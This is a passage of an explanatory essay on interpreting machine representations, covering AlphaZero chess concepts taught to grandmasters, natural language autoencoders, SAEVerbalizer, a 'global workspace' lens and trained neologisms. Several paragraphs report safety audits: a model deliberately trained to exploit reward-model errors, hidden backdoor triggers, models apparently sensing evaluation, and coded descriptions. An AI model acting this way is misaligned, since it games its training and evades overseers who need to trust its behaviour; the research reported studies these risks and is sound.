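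In the paper's examples, students trained on prototypes learned the concept much faster than those trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student played the concept's positions as well as a version of AlphaZero with 10,000 to 250,000 additional steps of ordinary training.

The students in these examples had completed only 16,000 training steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the 2022 study, judged that AlphaZero at that stage had only a crude understanding of what the pieces are worth. It also lost all 100 games to a version with twice as much training. The students may have been learning basic chess along with the concept. The comparison with random positions partly controls for this. But students trained on prototypes improved more even on random positions than students trained on them, so the prototypes seem to be better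 training material in general. Comparing prototypes of one advanced concept with prototypes of another would show more clearly how much of the learning was specific to one concept.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues give the figure together with the 20% rule for choosing a student, so some candidates may have failed because no suitable student existed, and others because the student didn't learn. Either way, the filter discards whatever a network can't learn by imitating moves in a limited set of examples. AlphaZero could have concepts too complicated to teach this way, and the filter would remove them. The remaining concepts can show that some of AlphaZero's concepts are teachable, but not what share.

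### New to human games or new to human language

The last filter removes concepts that already appear in human games. Schut and colleagues took the activations from each set of games and found their main directions of variation, in order of importance. They then measured how well the first k directions from each set could reconstruct the concept vector v. The novelty score is the error with the human directions minus the error with AlphaZero's:

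$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\|^2$$

Here uʰ and uᵃ are the directions from human games and AlphaZero's games, and β and γ are the weights that give the best fit. A concept passed only if the score was positive for every value of k the researchers tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 passed the teaching stage and 17 or 18 also passed this one.

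A concept can turn up regularly in human games and still have a positive novelty score because it is more prominent in AlphaZero's. Suppose the activations from human games vary most along (1, 0) and those from AlphaZero's games vary most along (0, 1). If we use only that one direction for each set of games, the concept vector (0.6, 0.8) has an error of 0.64 for human games and 0.36 for AlphaZero's, so its novelty score is 0.28. But the activations from human games may also vary along (0, 1), only less than along (1, 0).

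The comparison may also favour AlphaZero's games because the concept vectors came from positions in those games. Researchers could check this by extracting concepts that players already name, such as open files, from AlphaZero's games and calculating their novelty scores. If most of them also passed, the filter would be detecting where a vector came from rather than whether the concept is new.

The score also uses AlphaZero's network to represent both sets of games. If human players use a distinction that AlphaZero doesn't represent, it can't appear in the human directions. And players may understand an idea but rarely use it, perhaps because it is too risky or takes too much calculation during a game.

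The score doesn't involve words, so a concept that has a name but seldom occurs in human games could pass. A concept that players use constantly but have no word for would probably fail, because it would be well represented in their games. If the labeller's quality had a counterpart in chess, this filter would probably reject it. The method is designed to find concepts that only machines have, so it misses unnamed concepts that people and machines share.

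Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is hard to establish. They point out that an advanced concept will usually be related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing material, and that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing ideas because words are tied to them. A truly novel concept, they write, "may require a new corresponding term". They measured novelty numerically partly because their method produces a vector and a set of positions, without a verbal description to compare with existing chess vocabulary.

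### Linking a new concept to named ones

To get some idea of what a vector means, Schut and colleagues built a graph that connects AlphaZero's concepts with labelled ones. According to their preprint, they measured how strongly each concept was present in a few thousand positions, then used regression to predict each concept's presence from all the others. If concept A helped predict concept B at the 5% significance level, they drew an arrow from A to B.

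One of AlphaZero's concepts involves improving piece placement while exploiting weaknesses in the opponent's position. Its strongest links were to "space", which is how much of the board a player controls, and "recapture". The arrow from the new concept to White's space was positive, but an arrow in the opposite direction was negative. The researchers suggest that the plan aims to gain space, which is easier for a player who has little to begin with. They explain the link to recapture by noting that some of the plans win back material a few moves later. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers came up with them after seeing the graph and might have explained different signs just as easily.

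The graph also has so many arrows that a link to "space" narrows down a concept's meaning only a little. After the researchers removed 580 of the 1,371 concepts for being almost perfectly correlated with others, the graph still had 180,609 of the 625,681 possible arrows, or 29%. A test at the 5% level would produce about 31,000 arrows even if none of the concepts were related.

There is some evidence that the links are meaningful. The researchers trained students on one concept and tested them on others. Because some concepts might be easier than others, they subtracted the score of a student trained on random data. The students did significantly better on concepts linked to the one they had learned than on unlinked ones.

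But "related to space and recapture" doesn't define the concept. Similarly, telling the labeller that her quality has something to do with fur and shape would be true but wouldn't be enough to sort a new object. The same measurements could be more useful if the regression used only named concepts. The variation it failed to predict would then show how much of the new concept the existing chess vocabulary leaves out, at least when its terms are simply added together.

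The vector can be used to score a new position, but a human player can't interpret its 16,384 numbers. Schut and colleagues tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters by showing them positions and lines of play, without names or descriptions. All four solved more of AlphaZero's puzzles afterwards.

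## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess. All four have held a world championship title. Schut and colleagues wanted such strong players because they suspected that only top human experts could pick up something AlphaZero had learned that was new to people.

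### Teaching by example

In the first phase, each player looked at a set of chess positions, chose a move in each and wrote down their reasoning. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. The third phase tested them again on new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

Each test had four positions per concept, and the researchers randomly assigned the positions to tests. Three players worked on three concepts each and the fourth worked on four, so the study covered 13 concepts. The players worked at home. According to the preprint by Schut and colleagues, they had two hours for each test and one hour for AlphaZero's solutions. For a player with 12 positions, that is ten minutes per position and five minutes per solution.

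The researchers never named or defined any concept for the players, or told them which concept a position belonged to. Chess coaches often teach in a similar way, by setting puzzles on a theme. The labeller at the factory could also teach a new colleague this way. He would guess her verdicts on a few objects, see her actual verdicts, and then try new objects. Neither would need a word for the quality she goes by.

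### How strong the improvement is

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Player | First test | Last test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The totals are sums of the counts in the 2025 paper. The preprint gives the fourth player's last score as 44%, which fits 7 out of 16 and would make the total 24 out of 52. The 2025 paper lists 7 out of 15 but gives this player's gain as 6 percentage points, which also fits 16. The one-puzzle difference hardly affects the overall result.

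If every puzzle were an independent trial, a standard comparison of the two totals would give a p-value of about 0.02. That means a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if nothing had changed between the tests. But the 103 answers probably contain less information than 103 independent trials would, because a player who grasps one concept may solve three of its puzzles, and a player who is tired on the day of the test may miss several.

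One can also count concepts or players instead of puzzles. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as lopsided as eight to two, in either direction, would happen about 11% of the time. All four players improved. Under the same assumption, four players would all move in the same direction 12.5% of the time, which is the lowest figure this test can give with four people. These tests are cautious because they ignore the size of each gain.

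Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The standard error doesn't fit their other figures. The 13 changes have to add up to 11 extra puzzles, and the two falls cost at least one puzzle each, so the eight rises must add up to at least 13. The changes vary least if five of the rises are 2, three are 1, and both falls are 1. The standard error is then

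$$\sqrt{\frac{(5 \times 2^2 + 3 \times 1^2 + 2 \times 1^2) - 11^2/13}{13 \times 12}} \approx 0.32,$$

and any other pattern makes it larger. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, compared with the seven that the published figures imply. It may still pass the usual 5% threshold, but not by much.

Much of the improvement also came from the first player, who got nothing right in the first test and contributed 5 of the 11 extra correct answers. The other three went from 13 out of 40 (33%) to 19 out of 39 (49%). Schut and colleagues accept that the sample is small and call the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

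### A bishop that goes the long way round

One grandmaster improved from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4 on a concept whose examples include a position from early in a game. White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural move that brings the piece into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead, further up the board. Black can attack it there by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3, where the grandmaster wanted it.

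White's pieces end up on the same squares with or without the detour, but Black's pawn is now on h6, and Black's king is about to take shelter behind the pawns on that side. In AlphaZero's main line, Black soon moves a knight out of the way so that a bishop attacks White's queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the usual piece values, White has given up 9 points for 6.

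The queen sacrifice gives White the better position if Black's pawn is on h6, because Black's king is exposed, but it loses if the pawn is still on h7. Grandmasters are familiar with both provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, and the hard part is seeing that the first makes the second work.

The player missed this move because it came from the first test, before any teaching. It therefore illustrates what there was to learn, while the evidence of learning is the two later puzzles that the player solved. Even that evidence is weak for a single concept. Suppose the player could already solve two of the concept's eight puzzles. A random split would put both of them in the last test with a probability of

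$$\frac{4}{8} \times \frac{3}{7} \approx 21\%,$$

and the score would go from 0 to 2 without any learning.

### Giving up material for space

The preprint by Schut and colleagues also describes a failure involving a concept in which AlphaZero gives up material to gain space. A player can count the lost material immediately, but the extra space may not help for many moves.

Another puzzle from the bishop concept shows how hard such a trade is to find. AlphaZero moves White's queen to d2, a quiet move with no obvious threat. Five moves later, it pushes a pawn from in front of its own king to b4, where Black's queen can take it with check. Most players learn to avoid both losing pawns and exposing their king. Here the sacrifice opens the position while Black's pieces are badly placed, and White gains space.

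The grandmaster missed this idea too. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster said the queen move was useful because it stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects a pawn on f4 and prepares the push to b4, but called the plan "not natural". Similar comments on other puzzles included a description of one position as "very complicated" and praise for an idea that was "hard to spot" even with the answer available.

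Understanding a move after seeing it is different from finding the next one. The players had an hour with the solutions and generally liked them, but their scores did not improve on 5 of the 13 concepts. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) argues that people won't adopt a superior strategy unless they can easily recognise that it is better. This is harder when the strategy's drawbacks are immediate and its benefits come much later.

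### Learning the concept or learning the test

The scores could have gone up for reasons other than learning these concepts. By the last test, a player had spent three hours on puzzles of an unusual kind. Grandmasters have solved thousands of puzzles, so a few hours of ordinary practice seems unlikely to help them much, but getting used to the format might.

Differences in difficulty between the tests are a bigger worry for individual concepts than for the study as a whole. The random split prevents the researchers from saving the easy puzzles for the final test, but with four puzzles per test, one test can still be much easier than the other by chance. These differences tend to cancel out over 13 concepts.

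The players may also have learned what sort of move AlphaZero tends to play. After an hour with its solutions, a grandmaster might conclude that the natural move is usually wrong and start looking for quiet retreats and strange sacrifices. This would raise the score on almost any set of AlphaZero puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the possibility but reply that top players look for non-obvious moves anyway. That is a fair point about positions in general, but the first player's 0 out of 12 suggests that at least one of them was initially looking for the wrong kind of move for this test. Kramnik, however, had already studied AlphaZero's chess with three of the researchers, so he probably had less to gain from seeing its style in the puzzles.

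Scoring by agreement with AlphaZero makes this problem worse. According to their preprint, Schut and colleagues did not restrict the puzzles to positions with one clearly best move, so a player could find a different move that was almost as good and get no credit. A player can then improve their score by learning which of two good moves AlphaZero tends to choose. To guard against lucky guesses, the researchers marked a right move as wrong if the player gave the wrong reasons for it. But a marker has to judge what the player wrote, and one who knows which test an answer comes from could be more generous to later answers.

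AlphaZero and the players may also choose moves by different criteria. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero plays for the best result against perfect replies, while people consider their opponent's limited strength, time and energy. A grandmaster who avoids a queen sacrifice may understand the idea but think it too risky for a human to play.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises another objection, using the bishop move as an example. People often know a concept and spot it on the board, but reject the move because they miss a critical reply several moves later. Judging an idea can also be harder than finding it. On this view, the grandmasters gave wrong answers in the first test because their calculation was weaker, not because they lacked a concept. The objection explains the low first scores better than it explains the improvement, because reading solutions for an hour wouldn't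 make anyone calculate much faster, though the reading might show them which lines deserve more time.

A control group would help separate these explanations. Schut and colleagues had one for the student network, a copy they trained on random positions. Neither the preprint nor the 2025 paper reports one for the players. Recruiting more world champions would be difficult, but each player could serve as their own control. A player with four concepts could take both tests on all of them and study AlphaZero's solutions for only two. Practice and familiarity with AlphaZero's style should raise all four scores by about the same amount. If scores rose more on the two studied concepts, the difference would be better evidence that the player had learned them.

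### Later teaching studies

No direct replication with AlphaZero's concepts appears to have come out by October 2026. Newer chess experiments use some of the controls that the grandmaster study lacks, but for other purposes.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes an experiment that taught people forks and pins, two basic attacking ideas. A program recommended moves, and learners received a useful explanation, a placebo explanation or none. The placebo condition tests whether people do better just because they were given something that looks like an explanation. Each puzzle had only one correct sequence of moves, which avoids the problem of near-equal alternatives. But forks and pins have had names for a long time, and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves.

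The human experiment in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) controls for differences in puzzle difficulty. Each participant solves 30 puzzles, ten without help, ten with a strategy written by a person and ten with one written by a language model. The conditions rotate across participants, so an easy batch of puzzles can't always favour the same one. The text stays on the screen while the participant plays, so the experiment tests whether a description helps with the puzzle beside it. Showing that the description taught a concept would require a further test after the text was removed.

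*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a different test. A model could teach someone a "superhuman chess concept" through examples and quizzes. The person would then predict whether the concept is present in new positions, and researchers would compare these predictions with the model's own values. A player could pass without being able to calculate the winning line, which would answer the Lichess objection. The test would also better measure whether the player has the concept, since the player has to sort new cases. For AlphaZero's concepts, the comparison positions would need to look equally strange, or players could pass by recognising positions that call for an odd move.

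*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) places such tests in an older scheme with three levels of machine learning. A weak learner gets better at prediction from data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches its hypothesis to people, measurably improving their performance beyond what they could otherwise achieve. Schut and colleagues tried to reach the last level without stating the concepts explicitly, by going straight from AlphaZero's activations to examples. They had no control group, although the definition requires a comparison with what the players could have achieved without the teaching.

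Other research also provides evidence that people learn from game-playing programs. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* treats AlphaGo and AlphaZero as cases where machine discoveries led to new human intuitions. It contrasts them with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but has not yet given biologists new intuitions. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) adds to research on what Go players have learned from programs. Players usually learn from programs over years of studying games and engine output, so what they learn is hard to trace to any single concept.

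### New concepts or new uses of old ones

The players and the researchers explain AlphaZero's moves in ordinary chess terms such as weakness, sacrifice, space and king safety. Schut and colleagues write that the new concepts often combine familiar ones in ways that break with traditional principles. They suggest that people learn to associate certain ideas with certain kinds of position, while AlphaZero forms its own associations. For example, it gives less weight to material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. The study therefore gives better evidence of new uses for named concepts than of concepts that words can't express.

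A new use of named ideas can still be an unnamed concept. All three features in the labeller's judgment have names, but she has no word for the way she weighs them. In the bishop puzzle, a player can understand "provoke a weakness" and "sacrifice the queen" without knowing which positions call for both, which can depend on whether one pawn has moved one square. If AlphaZero's network has a reliable way of recognising such positions, chess players have no term for it.

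It is less clear whether the bishop concept has a usable description. Schut and colleagues linked it to "space" and "recapture", but that description would fit a great many positions, and they admit that it may not capture the concept fully. They also say that it may not be obvious what the bishop puzzle and the queen puzzle have in common. This could be because the concept is real but has no short description, or because the vector happens to group unrelated plans.

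Even if all of the improvement in scores came from learning, it doesn't settle whether the concepts have short descriptions. The researchers gave the players no labels, but the players could have made up their own. They wrote down their thoughts at every stage, and one of them might have summarised the solutions as "before a sacrifice, check whether you can damage the king's cover first." If that was enough to solve the new puzzles, the concept had a short description that nobody had yet proposed.

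An experiment could directly compare teaching by example with teaching by description. Some players would study AlphaZero's examples, others would read the best description anyone could write, and both groups would then try new positions. If the examples helped and the description didn't, the concept would be a much better candidate for one that existing words fail to convey. Schut and colleagues have published all the positions from their human study, so other researchers could run this comparison without access to AlphaZero.

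## Describing machine representations in words, old and new

AlphaZero outputs only moves and evaluations, so people have to find words for its concepts. A language model produces text, so researchers can train a copy of it to describe the original's activations. Where existing words are inadequate, researchers can add a new word to the model's vocabulary and use examples to train its meaning.

### Turning an activation into text and back

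A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation from the model under study and writes a text of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor estimates the activation from that text alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method and used it on three of Anthropic's Claude models.

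The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of a word's embedding. An untrained copy has never received such input, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to predict the activations from the guesses.

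In the main stage of training, which doesn't use the guesses, the verbalizer writes a text for each activation h, and the reconstructor turns that text into an estimate ĥ. The reconstructor learns to bring ĥ closer to h, while reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer to write texts that lead to closer estimates. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing near its starting style.

The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

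$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the estimates are no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means they are perfect. If guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.50 and the estimates give 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The first stage of training typically produced an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main stage raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

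This is still a text-anchored proposer, but it has an advantage over VisDiff because the verbalizer gets a lower reward if it omits details needed for the reconstruction. A captioner is not penalized for leaving out the depth of the fur.

Researchers using a verbalizer also don't have to guess the concept in advance. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples that paired English translations of prompts with untranslated answers.

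Free text can also express a concept that a fixed set of features lacks. In another test, an automated auditor investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. A sparse autoencoder had features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The verbalizer sometimes labelled the behaviour "known reward model biases". But the fake documents used to train the model had already described this concept.

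### What the missing variance can and can't show

The remaining 20 to 40% of the variance may overstate how much of an activation words can't express. Some of it may reflect too little training. FVE was growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and in an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half. The text is also much shorter than many of the passages behind the activations, so it may leave out details that would be easy to describe. And the reconstructor can make mistakes even when the text is accurate.

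Variance is a poor measure of importance, too. Suppose the quality the factory labeller goes by accounts for 1% of the variance in a model's activations. A text that omits this quality could still reach an FVE of 0.99, while a text that preserves it could reach only 0.7 because it lost other information.

The part that the text does explain may also include unnamed concepts. A verbalizer with no word for the labeller's quality could still convey it by writing that an object resembles a red furred egg and a blue furred cube. A more informative test would be to fit a concept vector to her examples and apply it to the rebuilt activations. If the vector sorted new objects correctly from the original activations but not from the rebuilt ones, her concept would have been lost somewhere between the two. People could then try to describe the concept themselves, to test whether words can convey it.

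Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model holds some information in a form it can't put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to report the trigger, even though other methods can detect it. They call the concern speculative and say it hasn't been an obstacle in their audits so far. But those audits looked for things people could already describe, such as signs that a model suspects it is being tested.

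### Good reconstructions from false statements

The verbalizer's descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source not mentioned in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a passage's theme were right more often than statements about its details, and that most false statements had some connection to the passage. They therefore read the descriptions for themes, and trust a statement more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

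The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat throughout training. If only true statements helped the reconstructor, training should have gradually removed the false ones. Deleting a true statement did increase the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the trend was noisy.

A 2026 replication on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, found that training made the descriptions less accurate. In the main stage, FVE rose from 0.61 to 0.70, while the share of plausible statements, meaning those true of the passage, fell from 21% to 7.6%. The researchers then trained a second autoencoder on starting texts in which Claude had been told to say only false things. Its FVE reached 0.68, but only 0.7% of its final statements were plausible.

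The replication used a fifth as many documents as the original training on the same model, so these figures may not carry over to larger systems. In the Claude Opus 4.6 version, 64% of statements about themes and 24% of statements about details were plausible, even though its FVE was only 0.61. A higher FVE therefore doesn't guarantee truer descriptions.

In a more encouraging result from the same replication, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting text, and it disappeared from the verbalizer's descriptions within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. The sentence took up space and was the same for every activation, so it couldn't help the reconstructor tell them apart. Training seems to remove useless statements much more reliably than false ones.

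False texts can work so well partly because they aren't entirely false. Claude almost always quoted the end of the passage correctly, even in texts that were supposed to be false. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached 0.67.

False statements can also work as a code. Suppose a verbalizer swapped "red" with "blue", "egg" with "cube" and "furred" with "smooth", so that it described a red furred egg as a blue smooth cube. A reconstructor that had learned the swaps could still rebuild every activation perfectly from these false descriptions.

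Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. FVE dropped only slightly, which is good evidence that the information isn't hidden in exact wording or word order. But the swapped vocabulary could pass the same tests, since the reconstructor might treat "an azure, sleek block" like "a blue, smooth cube".

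A complete swap is unlikely to develop when the starting texts use words in their ordinary senses and a penalty discourages large changes in style. But in some early experiments without those starting texts, the descriptions became garbled even as FVE increased.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction would be the wrong test even if every statement about the passage were true. They separate the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that explains what it does in the model. Their example is a description of a state that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" because the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might need only the words, in which case the explanation about bad news could be false or missing without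 affecting the score.

The deletion experiment doesn't answer this objection, because it tested only statements about the passage. Changing a description and observing what the model does is a better test. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit and related words in the description to fit a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" replacing "rabbit" as the most common rhymes.

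The rhyme experiment shows that the activation is causally connected to the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept such results, but point out that the evidence comes from the change in the model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. An activation can also affect behaviour without having the role the description gives it.

Šekrst and Geld make the same point about tests of whether a model suspects it is being evaluated. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned evaluation more often on safety and capability tests than in ordinary use. On 7 of 16 tests, more than 5% of the transcripts had such descriptions, although the model never mentioned being tested in its answers. Making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce the mentions. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that merely tracked artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way, so the results don't establish that the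 model believes it is being tested.

Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting the two parts of a description separately, testing a sample of the explanations by changing the model's activations, and publishing the error rate for statements that people can check. They acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already treat descriptions as hypotheses and back up their case studies with other methods, so the criticism applies mainly to people who take a good reconstruction as proof. Even so, independent checks are hardest to find for a model's hidden beliefs and goals, which the auditors most want to know about.

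Similarly, a text might identify the labeller's concept to the reconstructor without conveying it to her. A description is useful on a list of candidates only if it helps people sort new objects, which FVE doesn't measure.

### Describing one direction at a time

A natural language autoencoder describes the whole activation at one token, which may combine many concepts. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a single direction, that of one feature in a sparse autoencoder. It adds this direction to a language model's activations while the model reads a prompt that ends "The target concept is:". The researchers fine-tuned the model's later layers to complete the sentence with a short explanation. The usual method instead names a feature by comparing the texts that activate it most.

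They trained it on up to 48,000 features whose explanations came from Neuronpedia, a public database, and tested it on others. A language model judged whether the new explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's. The best version, based on Gemma 3 27B, had these results:

| Test features | Number | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Same quality standard as the training features | 1,000 | 52.3% |
| Stricter standard, from the whole set of features | 1,000 | 56.1% |
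| Stricter standard, from the low-numbered features | 200 | 80.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the same model's descriptions matched Neuronpedia's for at most 2.5% of the features in any of these groups, so the program clearly learned something about reading directions. But Meng and colleagues note that agreement doesn't establish correctness, because Neuronpedia's explanations can also be wrong. Where the two differed, the program's description was sometimes more precise. Neuronpedia described one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer gave "forever", the word that consistently activated it most.

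How the researchers chose the features matters more for unnamed concepts than the scores do. They first inspected 200 random features from another layer by hand. For 155 of them, the texts that activated the feature most had no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's explanation was accurate for 23 of the other 45, or only 11.5% of all 200.

Because of this, Meng and colleagues used a language model to select features with consistent patterns and good existing explanations, both for training and for testing. This makes sense for training, but in testing it excludes any feature that Neuronpedia's method had failed to put into words. The test scores are therefore weak evidence of how the program would do on unnamed concepts.

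Some of the 155 features may respond to nothing in particular, and others may follow a pattern that people didn't recognise. The 22 features with a clear pattern but a bad explanation would be a better place to start looking for unnamed concepts, although better wording may be enough to explain many of them.

The researchers also added two directions at once, in equal parts. A feature for love and enthusiasm combined with one for coffee gave "love of coffee", and a feature for deadlines combined with one for exhaustion gave "deadlines and exhaustion". In these selected examples, the program could describe a mixture with a phrase, but the phrases don't give the proportions. For the labeller's direction, such a program might produce "blue furry eggs", which leaves out that fur counts most and that she also keeps blue furred cubes.

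### Representations that are ready to become words

A person can describe a deliberate plan but not the processing that adjusts her posture. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) starts from this distinction, and the accompanying paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looks for a similar one inside language models.

The method is a refinement of the logit lens, which Shahgir and colleagues used on squiggles. The logit lens ignores the layers between an activation and the model's last step, while the newer version, called the Jacobian lens, estimates what those layers usually do. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activation would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix:

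$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by this matrix and applying the model's last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score means that the activation would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to write that token, now or later. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

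Each token gets its own direction, and there are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions may span the whole space of activations. Large vocabularies caused the same problem for the argument about text embeddings. The researchers therefore define a narrower set, the J-space, which contains only the points that a few token directions can produce with non-negative weights. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

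These results suggest that a language model does much of its processing in a form that it isn't about to put into words. They don't show that people lack names for whatever lies outside the J-space. A model may track a word's part of speech or the length of a line in characters, and English can describe both even if they lie outside the J-space. The lens in its basic form also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it can miss a concept that takes a phrase to express.

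A concept inside the J-space may also have no name. If "furred", "egg-shaped" and "blue" were each a single token with its own direction, the labeller's weighted sum of those directions would lie in the J-space, even though no single word names the combination.

### Training the meaning of a new word

Natural language autoencoders and SAEVerbalizer both describe representations in existing words. Hewitt and colleagues argued in 2025 for adding new words and gave a small demonstration of how to train them. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea more thoroughly on Gemma 3 4B.

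The researchers froze the model, added one new word to its vocabulary, and trained only that word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word when the model reads it. The embedding started as a copy of the one for an unrelated word such as "accurate". Each training example consisted of a question, a request such as "Give me a [new word] answer", a response that showed the concept and a response that didn't. Training made the first response more likely relative to the second. After training, the model could interpret the new word in a prompt but couldn't use it in its own responses.

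The researchers trained a new word for each of seven concepts, with 2,100 examples per concept. They then asked the model what each word meant, either by requesting synonyms or by asking 12 open questions and having Gemini 2.5 Flash condense the answers into a longer description. To test a definition, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured its effect on the answers to 100 other questions.

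The score is the share of the gap between ordinary answers and training answers that the prompt closes:

$$\frac{x - x_{\text{ordinary}}}{x_{\text{training}} - x_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training answers for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2. A prompt that brought the average down to 22 would close about half the gap. A score above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the training answers.

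| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The new words worked well for every concept except long answers, and the long descriptions did almost as well on average. The synonyms did much worse. The first synonym for each concept closed an average of 25% of the gap, and choosing the best synonym for each concept afterwards would raise that average only to 39%. About half of the 25% comes from one word, "statement", the first synonym for single-sentence answers. The first synonyms for the other six concepts closed an average of 15%.

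A new word can outperform a description even when ordinary English can express the concept. The new word for frequent use of "like" closed 103% of the gap, while the description closed 32%. English speakers can simply write "use the word 'like' as often as possible", so the difference must come from the description these models wrote or the way Gemma followed it.

A description can also score well without capturing the concept. The description for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, but it instructed Gemma to be confused or unhelpful, and often to reply with a random word or string of characters. Someone who wanted incorrect answers for a quiz wouldn't recognise this as what they had in mind. Like FVE, the score measures whether a text has the right effect on a model, but people may understand the text differently.

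### "Give me a lack answer"

When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of its new word for single-sentence answers, it listed "lack". When they then asked it for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to a single sentence. Its "lack" recipe for tiramisu ended with "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Gemini 2.5 Flash, a separate model that had never encountered the new word, also gave shorter answers when asked for "a lack answer", with the median falling from 37 sentences to 4.

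Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated to the concept but that consistently produces the same behaviour in models. Other examples had weaker effects. For example, asking for an "unrivaled" answer closed 25% of the gap for flattery.

The oddness of the request doesn't seem to fully explain the shorter answers, since asking for "a record answer", with another synonym from Gemma's list, closed none of the gap. Still, "machine-only" may be too strong. A person might also guess that a "lack answer" should leave things out, and "unrivaled" is the sort of word that flatterers use.

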